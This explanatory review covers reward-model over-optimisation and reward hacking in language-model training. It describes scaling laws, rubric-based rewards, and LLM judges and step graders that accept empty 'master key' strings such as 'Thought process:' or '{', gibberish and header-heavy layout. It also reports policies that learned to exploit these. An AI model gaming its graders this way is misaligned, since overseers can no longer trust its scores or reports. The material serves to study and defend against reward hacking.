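Training against an imperfect reward model typically improves answers at first and later makes them worse, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the study used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the study used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It then trained GPT-3 policies using the smaller models as proxies for the true reward.

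Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is a − b ln d − b. It reaches zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the true reward peaks at

d = e^(a/b − 1),

where it equals b times d. It is back at its starting level when ln d = a/b, which is e ≈ 2.72 times as far out as the peak.

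For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. By d ≈ 12.2, the policy is no better than before training. If b falls to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.1 and moves to d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. A modest reduction in b therefore allows much more training before the true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a.

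Choosing the best of n sampled answers by proxy score gave a similar curve, d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers much longer than is useful. Gao and colleagues had seen trained policies in other experiments write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Noise alone can't produce the decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with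 equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward still rises with the proxy.

In these experiments, policies trained with and without a KL penalty reached the same true reward at the same KL divergence from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

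Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula with the logarithm fitted those results too, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

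Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help, and that fewer than about 2,000 leave a reward model little better than chance, but they had no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

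σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. Past a certain point, allowing the policy to move further brings nothing unless there is more data, and the data helps only through the square root of a logarithm.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward that each proxy could deliver rose linearly with √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though ln M did nearly as well. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(ln M) grows by only about 40%. No human supplied labels for these tests. They also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the law still needs checking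 under reinforcement learning.

### Errors at the top of the scale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that nearly all the damage from a reward model's mistakes comes from confusion among the highest-scoring answers.

Their argument starts from the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of strength β. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let the true reward of an answer be its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A function f turns true reward into proxy reward, and it may shuffle the ranks but must use the same scale evenly. The average true reward after training is then

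∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the answers that get proxy reward u. The KL divergence comes out the same for every such f. With β = 0.1, the weight e^(u/β) is about 22,000 times larger at the top of the scale than at the bottom, so mistakes near the bottom hardly count.

Applying the formula to three reward models shows the difference. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order of the worse half, and one reverses the order of the better half. The starting policy averages 0.5.

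| β | KL divergence | All ranked correctly | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

With light training, the three reward models are hard to tell apart. With heavier training, the one that is wrong about bad answers works as well as a perfect one, while the one that is wrong about good answers produces a small gain and then loses most of it to over-optimisation.

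The weight in the formula depends on the proxy reward, not the true one. Mistakes in scoring bad answers are harmless in the table only because those answers stay in the bottom half. A template response with a top score from the grader would do at least as much damage as ranking good answers in the wrong order. The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, which isn't true if the grader gives a bonus for layout.

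A reward model needs to learn from excellent answers to rank them correctly, but a weak policy seldom writes any. Developers can take them from stronger models, but a Bradley–Terry model may then learn the stronger model's style. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore use a rubric, which lists yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

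OpenAI's GPT-4.1 drafts the rubric from the prompt alone. The procedure then repeats two steps:

1. Score a pool of answers from stronger models with the current rubric and take the top two.
2. Show both to GPT-4.1, which looks for what distinguishes them and rewrites the rubric to capture it.

One of their examples is a medical question about a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly named a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric's new criteria included recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer did so, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

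The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using 5,000 prompts each for general and medical questions and 1,147 for finance. GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against the criteria. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. HealthBench, a separate medical test, uses criteria written by experts.

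| Rubric used in training | General, wins | Medical, wins | HealthBench score | Finance, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% |
| First draft | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Revised on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Revised on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Revised on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
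| Revised on four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

In longer training runs on the medical and finance prompts, policies trained on the first draft of the rubric or on a rubric revised once peaked early and then declined quickly. With four great and diverse pairs, policies still declined, but much later.

The Bradley–Terry models did worse on the medical prompts. One trained on the policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304, while one trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers led to 22.4% and 0.280. Training on both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303, which suggests that the reward model learned from Gemini's answers to favor features that a judge likes but that don't improve the medical content. These results may not hold for Bradley–Terry models trained on more data, since each set had only about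 5,000 pairs and Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that others have succeeded with millions.

Measurements of the rubrics partly support the theory. On pairs of strong answers, the first-draft rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors, and the rubric revised on four great pairs did so 49.2% of the time. On pairs of weak answers, agreement rose less, from 66.2% to 68.9%. But the rubric from the diverse pool, which produced the best policies, agreed slightly less often on strong answers (47.9%), so accuracy on those answers can't be the whole explanation.

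The win rates also need some caution because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. This was a deliberate choice to keep disagreement between two models from affecting the comparison, but it means a policy could win by matching GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain from 0.300 to 0.351 is therefore stronger evidence than the win rates. Rubrics don't eliminate reward hacking either, since a policy can learn to satisfy their criteria only superficially.

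### High scores for text without meaning

A reward model can give its highest scores to text that no person would recognise as an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that would score well on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2, a leading test of reward models. Across 100 prompts, answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17.48, while two sets of gibberish, made of repeated fragments and scraps of different languages, averaged 33.64 and 43.78. All 800 texts in the higher-scoring set scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

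Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42, so the reward model does not favour all unfamiliar text. It gives nearly all nonsense low scores but rates a little of it above every good answer. An ordinary policy is unlikely to produce this high-scoring nonsense, because it starts out writing sentences. The result matters more for benchmarks, since a reward model can be the best available at ranking normal answers and still give its highest scores to text that no benchmark includes.

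### Why DeepSeek-R1's makers used rules for reasoning

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its first well-known reasoning models, it used rule-based rewards for mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes checks of the final answer, or test cases for code, plus a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to score either the outcome or the steps in these tasks. The main reason it gave was that such models had proved "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining them to keep up with the policy would also have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

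DeepSeek did use a preference reward model for writing and general conversation, which have no answer to check. It took several of the precautions that the evidence on bias suggests. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Across the whole set, winning and losing answers had similar lengths. During training, the reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it, and DeepSeek used it only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

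The precautions did not make longer use safe. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* shows a single run in which the reward from the model for general helpfulness kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The paper includes no run in which a neural reward model graded mathematics, so readers have only the developers' account of what happened when they tried one. Their caution fits the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which a policy that trains for long enough passes the peak. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned from rules alone, for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

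## Why do language-model judges accept answers with nothing in them?

A language-model judge usually has the correct answer in its prompt and only has to compare the submitted answer with it. Many judges still mark a colon, a blank space or the words "Thought process:" as correct. Researchers have measured this weakness in detail but have not fully explained it. A judge may not use the correct answer it is given, so when the submitted answer is empty, the verdict can depend on the rest of the prompt.

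### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each answer against a reference. The 7B model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small KL penalty.

After the run, the policy answered 5,000 new questions. It replied "Thought Process:" and nothing more to 94% of them, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

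### Ten empty answers on five datasets

To see whether other judges had the same fault, Zhao and colleagues put together ten answers with no content, which they call "master keys". Four are symbols: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

They submitted each of these to every problem in five datasets. Three are mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), MATH (5,000 competition problems) and 933 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, supplied 11,000 general questions between them. An empty answer is always wrong, so the false positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

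| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Answer and dataset in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
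| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Other groups had trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers. The rest are general-purpose models, and their prompt explicitly told them to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so accepting a colon as a solution violated that instruction.

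A judge's average acceptance rate for empty answers can hide a serious loophole. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems but "Solution" on only 0.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fewer than 1% of the empty answers on Multi-subject RLVR but 28% on AIME. For training, the worst case matters more than the average, because if the judge accepts a single phrase often enough, the policy can learn to output little else.

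Blocking the ten master keys would not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the three English openers and tried six of them on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to 50.0% of the GSM8K problems and "Solution:", with a colon added, as an answer to 36.6%.

All of these judges date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The Claude model is the May 2025 version, and the researchers used GPT-4o and o1 through a January 2025 version of OpenAI's API.

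Newer judges do better, but not uniformly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two open models released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. Both models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest commercial judges of 2026 would do.

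### Size, reasoning and the question in the prompt

Larger judges are not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues ran the test on seven Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly matched people's, so it was useless as a judge. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

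They also had the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict, and took the majority of five such verdicts. In a separate test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference. The table shows average false positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Dataset | Standard prompt | Reasoning and a vote of five | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
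| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Reasoning and voting helped on general questions but made results slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH. The effects differed for other judges. The rate at which Qwen2.5-7B accepted empty answers on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, while the rate for Llama-3-8B on AIME fell from 82.0% to about 8%. These tests always used reasoning and voting together, so the results don't separate their effects.

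Removing the question worked far better on mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it there. They advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They base the recommendation only on false positives and do not report how many correct answers the judge rejects when it can't see the question.

They noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the problem itself and compared its result with the reference. If the two matched, the submitted answer made no difference. They suspect that the largest Qwen models do the same, which would explain why removing the question helps so much.

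Some of their measurements fit this idea. Qwen2.5-72B accepted more empty answers on easy school arithmetic than on AIME problems, which it would more often fail to solve. The jump for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K fits too, since a small model can solve many of those problems if it has room to write out the steps. On AIME, the same change raised its rate only from 3.9% to 4.2%.

Other measurements do not fit this explanation, so self-solving may be one of several causes. Llama-3-70B accepted slightly more empty answers on AIME (89.1%) than on GSM8K (83.4%), and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted six times as many on AIME as on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning when it had no question to solve.

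### Retraining the judge on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy is to train a judge on examples of the failure. They started with the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it as an incorrect answer. A typical example is a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average. They kept the ten master keys out of these additions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined set. They call the resulting judges Master-RM.

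| Judge built on Qwen2.5-7B | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 160,000 graded answers (Multi-sub RM) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same plus 20,000 first sentences (Master-RM) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Ordinary training in checking answers accounts for most of the improvement, and the first sentences removed most of what was left while hardly reducing agreement.

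This protection does not cover every string. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found new strings that Master-RM accepted on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the dataset. These figures count a problem if any string from a large pool succeeds, so they are higher than averages over single strings. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of a real but wrong solution, Master-RM accepted none of the resulting answers. The general-purpose judges also did much better in that test, with average false-acceptance rates of at most 27.5%, so an answer with nothing in it is close to the worst case for a judge.

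### What rules miss and model judges accept

A rule-based verifier would never accept a colon as the answer to a sum, but it rejects many correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both errors, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, on problems from four mathematics collections. They used GPT-4o's labels as the standard, after checking that these closely matched human judgements.

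When the three rule-based verifiers in the study accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they wrongly rejected about 14% of correct answers. For example, a verifier may reject the policy's answer of 45° if the reference gives the angle as π/4. These errors were more common on harder problems and in answers from stronger models. On a set of general science questions, one widely used verifier accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

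To recover these losses, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a model judge rechecks the answers that the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, using a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters as the judge. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 57.3, compared with 55.0 after training with rules alone.

To improve the judge, they then fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model on about 20,000 examples of its own grading that agreed with GPT-4o, and named the result R1-Distill-Verifier. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it found 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Despite these gains, the policy learned to hack it.

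| Training problems and test | Rules alone | Rules and a judge that the policy did not hack | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.3 (untrained DeepSeek model) | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, the same benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 (General-Verifier) | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 (General-Verifier) | 35.9 |

The untrained policy scored 36.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, so training with the hacked judge left the policy slightly worse than before. Fine-tuning a judge does not always lead to this, since General-Verifier is also fine-tuned and produced good results in all of Huang and colleagues' runs.

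To detect the hacking, they sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers as an "oracle". On DeepScaleR, the reward from R1-Distill-Verifier surged after about 450 steps, while the oracle's reward later fell steeply. On the science questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap reached roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true gap may be larger, because GPT-4o also accepts some empty answers.

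The policy had learned on its own to fool the model judge by writing either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. The hybrid does not protect against either trick, because its rules reject both kinds of answer and pass them to the model judge.

The judge's written reasoning shows how it went wrong. In one case, the reference was 0.3 and the policy had submitted a lone symbol. The judge supplied the correct answer itself by reading the symbol as a set containing only 0.3, then accepted it on the grounds that such a set is equivalent to the number. In another case, the judge copied out several lines of gibberish and declared them equivalent to 2039191 without giving a reason.

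### Why the two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B

Huang and colleagues then tested many judges with 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the deceptive answers, though it accepted 66.8% of the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The larger Qwen2.5 models were also generally safer than the small ones, which reverses part of the earlier finding about size.

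The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for judges without special training and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. Zhao and colleagues' test shows how much including the question can by itself affect this model's judgments on mathematics.

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this fix is unreliable. With the same prompt, which omits the question, Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Huang and colleagues had reported only 8.3% for the same model on "empty symbols", but that figure averages over several symbols. One string can be far more effective than others of its kind, and a policy needs only one effective string to exploit the judge.

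### Verdicts without written reasoning

xVerify, a family of judges that output a verdict without any reasoning, resisted nearly everything in Huang and colleagues' tests. Its two models accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the deceptive answers. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted 18.8%, and the DeepSeek model it came from accepted 12.3%.

The resistance persisted in training. With the 3-billion-parameter xVerify in the hybrid, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's reward stayed below 0.004 at every reported checkpoint, up to step 550. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%, slightly above the 20.4% reached with the untrained DeepSeek judge.

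Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to sway the verdict, and that training on a choice between correct and incorrect teaches a judge to ignore surface features. Leaving out the reasoning can't be enough by itself, because Zhao and colleagues also asked for one-word verdicts and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. The most resistant judges in the two studies, xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, all give short verdicts and were trained to check answers.

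Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules recognise nearly all correct answers, and elsewhere combining rules with a judge, preferably one like xVerify.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test does not predict hacking

Most evaluations of judges use ordinary answers, and the vulnerable judges do well on those. Qwen2.5-72B reached a kappa of 0.88 with human graders in Zhao and colleagues' study, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same model agreed with people on 92% of answers to factual questions, compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

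Ordinary test sets contain almost no empty answers, so a judge that accepts them can still score well. Suppose a judge grades 98% of ordinary answers correctly but accepts "{" 85% of the time. If one test answer in 10,000 is just "{", this flaw lowers the judge's measured accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. If the policy then learns to write nothing but "{", the judge is right only 15% of the time.

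Listing a judge's loopholes is not enough either, because the policy has to write a deceptive answer before training can reinforce it. The untrained DeepSeek judge accepted many such answers in Huang and colleagues' tests, yet the policy never exploited it in training. They guessed that the policy was too weak to find the loopholes. Lyu and colleagues propose a quantity that can be measured before training, which they call exposure:

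exposure = answers sampled per step × share that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewards it collects in one training step. In one run with 256 answers per step, 2.13% of the policy's answers included the claim that an advanced algorithm had confirmed them, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. The exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. The judge accepted another claim, that the answer followed from certain theorems, on 90% of problems, but it appeared in only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the algorithm claim first, although the judge accepted the theorem claim at a higher rate.

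Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against seven judges in 36 main runs. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of those runs, and each time it started with the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12.

They compared predictors by calculating the probability that each one ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where guessing would give 0.5. Exposure scored 0.974 and the false positive rate 0.937. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy is at some disadvantage in this comparison because it has only one value for each judge on each set of problems, so it can't distinguish between patterns.

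Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against R1-Distill-Verifier and the DeepSeek model it came from. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original model in only one. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

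Blocking one pattern may just lead the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, the policy switched to another one in two of the runs, 10 or 20 steps later than before.

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled answers fit any of the 14 deceptive patterns, so the researchers planted the patterns in an earlier round of fine-tuning. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the examples in that round. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation. In six further runs, the researchers planted two patterns in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again identified the one that the policy exploited first.

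Other policies have found loopholes without being given them. The collapsed run that led to Zhao and colleagues' study is one example. Li and colleagues trained policies with Qwen3-30B as the judge and supplied no deceptive strings, yet training collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. After they retrained the judge to reject such strings, no runs collapsed.

### A policy that learned to write headers

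A judge can also accept a wrong answer because of how it is laid out. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a case from a project on teaching models when to decline a question. The project trained four models with four mixtures of rewards each, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

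Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then the policy's score on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions not used in training, rose from about 5% to about 95%. GPT-4o graded this test too. None of the other 15 runs showed anything similar, and the sudden jump made Su suspicious.

Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference. GPT-4o marked 5.3% of the untrained model's answers correct, and 8.0% contained the reference. In the post, Su doesn't explain why the final sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached about 95%, though both are far above 6.7%.

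The policy had learned to write longer answers with headers, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headers and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 22% and 13% in the other runs. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that weaker judges may accept wrong answers that are excessively long.

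Random variation in the grading does not explain the scores. Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five more times, and the scores stayed between 32% and 34%.

To test whether layout was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, and graded them again. Scores for the models that had not learned the trick rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, or by 12 to 17 when GPT-5 did the reformatting. The hacked policy's score on HotpotQA fell by about 4 or 5 points, which Su takes as a sign that its style already suited the judge almost perfectly. But on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's reformatting raised the hacked policy's score by 10 points, nearly as much as for the others. The reformatting model may also have corrected some answers, and Su does not report how many contained the reference answer after reformatting.

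Su then replaced the long grading prompt, full of examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The new judge also runs at temperature 0, which makes its verdicts nearly deterministic. Su reports no further hacking in many later training runs.

The absence of hacking in the later runs is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer. Only one of 16 runs with the old judge led to hacking, so at that rate, another 16 runs would have about a 36% chance of showing none. It would take about 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and Su does not say how many later runs there were. The later runs also used different models and data, and Su does not describe repeating the original run with the old judge. The case shows that a policy can learn to get high scores from GPT-4o with layout alone, but it gives no reliable estimate of how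 often that happens.

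## Why do graders of single steps reward fluent or empty reasoning?

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It can give a high score to a wrong step written in the style of a correct one, and it finds no mistake in a step that makes no claim. Policies have learned to exploit both weaknesses, in one case within 25 training steps. Step scores can still help, but mainly when something else checks the final answer.

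### How steps get their labels

People rated each step of many solutions as positive, negative or neutral to create PRM800K, a widely used training set from 2023. Such ratings become ambiguous after the first mistake. If a solution to the prime-number problem counts 9 as a prime and then adds up its list correctly, the arithmetic in the addition step is right, but the list it uses is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by labelling the solution so far instead of the isolated step, so everything after the first error counts as wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) expresses the same information as one number, the position of the first wrong step.

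Human ratings are expensive, so many developers estimate labels by simulation. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), which deals with problems that include diagrams, describes the usual method. A model takes the first i steps of a solution and finishes it N times. The estimate for step i is

mc_i = (number of finishes that reach the correct answer) / N,

and the step counts as potentially correct if mc_i is above zero.

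A step gets a favourable label if even one completion from it succeeds, so some wrong steps are labelled as correct. Suppose a model completes the prime-number solution eight times from the point where it has listed 9 as a prime. If only one completion removes the 9 and reaches the right answer, mc_i is 1/8 and the wrong step still gets a favourable label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this as a source of false positives. It uses a language model to find completions that succeed only by correcting the step, and counts them as failures.

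### How step scores become one reward

Reinforcement learning compares whole answers, so developers have to combine the step scores. The table applies five common ways of combining them to four invented answers.

| Answer and its step scores | Sum | Mean | Product | Last step | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two steps: 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
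| The same two steps and ten harmless remarks at 0.9 | 10.7 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One opening remark: 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last step of the first answer is almost certainly wrong, yet this answer gets a higher reward than the second, 2.8 to 1.7, when the step scores are summed. It gets a lower reward, 0.1 to 0.8, when only the lowest step score counts. Summing also rewards padding, since every harmless remark adds 0.9. An extra step can never raise the reward under the minimum.

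But under the minimum, extra steps can only lower the reward, so the safest answer is a single step that nobody could call wrong. The opening remark gets the highest reward under every rule in the table except the sum, because none of the rules depends on whether the answer solves the problem.

### One policy trained against two graders

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against two openly available step graders on problems from the 2024 AIME. The reward came only from the grader, and the researchers tracked correct answers separately.

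Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of eventual success after each step, so the score of the last step served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 as the policy learned to write elaborate but incorrect mathematics. Accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4%, about one of the 30 problems in that year's two exam papers.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identifies the first error in a solution, so the reward was the lowest score given to any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. Every answer had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

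This is easier to explain than why language-model judges fail on similar openers. The sentence contains no mistake, and with only one step, the minimum step score is that step's score.

### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the Skywork grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's answers to the 2025 exam reworded without changing the mathematics. The policy had not trained on this exam. If it had learned to reason better, the rewording should make no difference.

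| Answers to the 2025 exam | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

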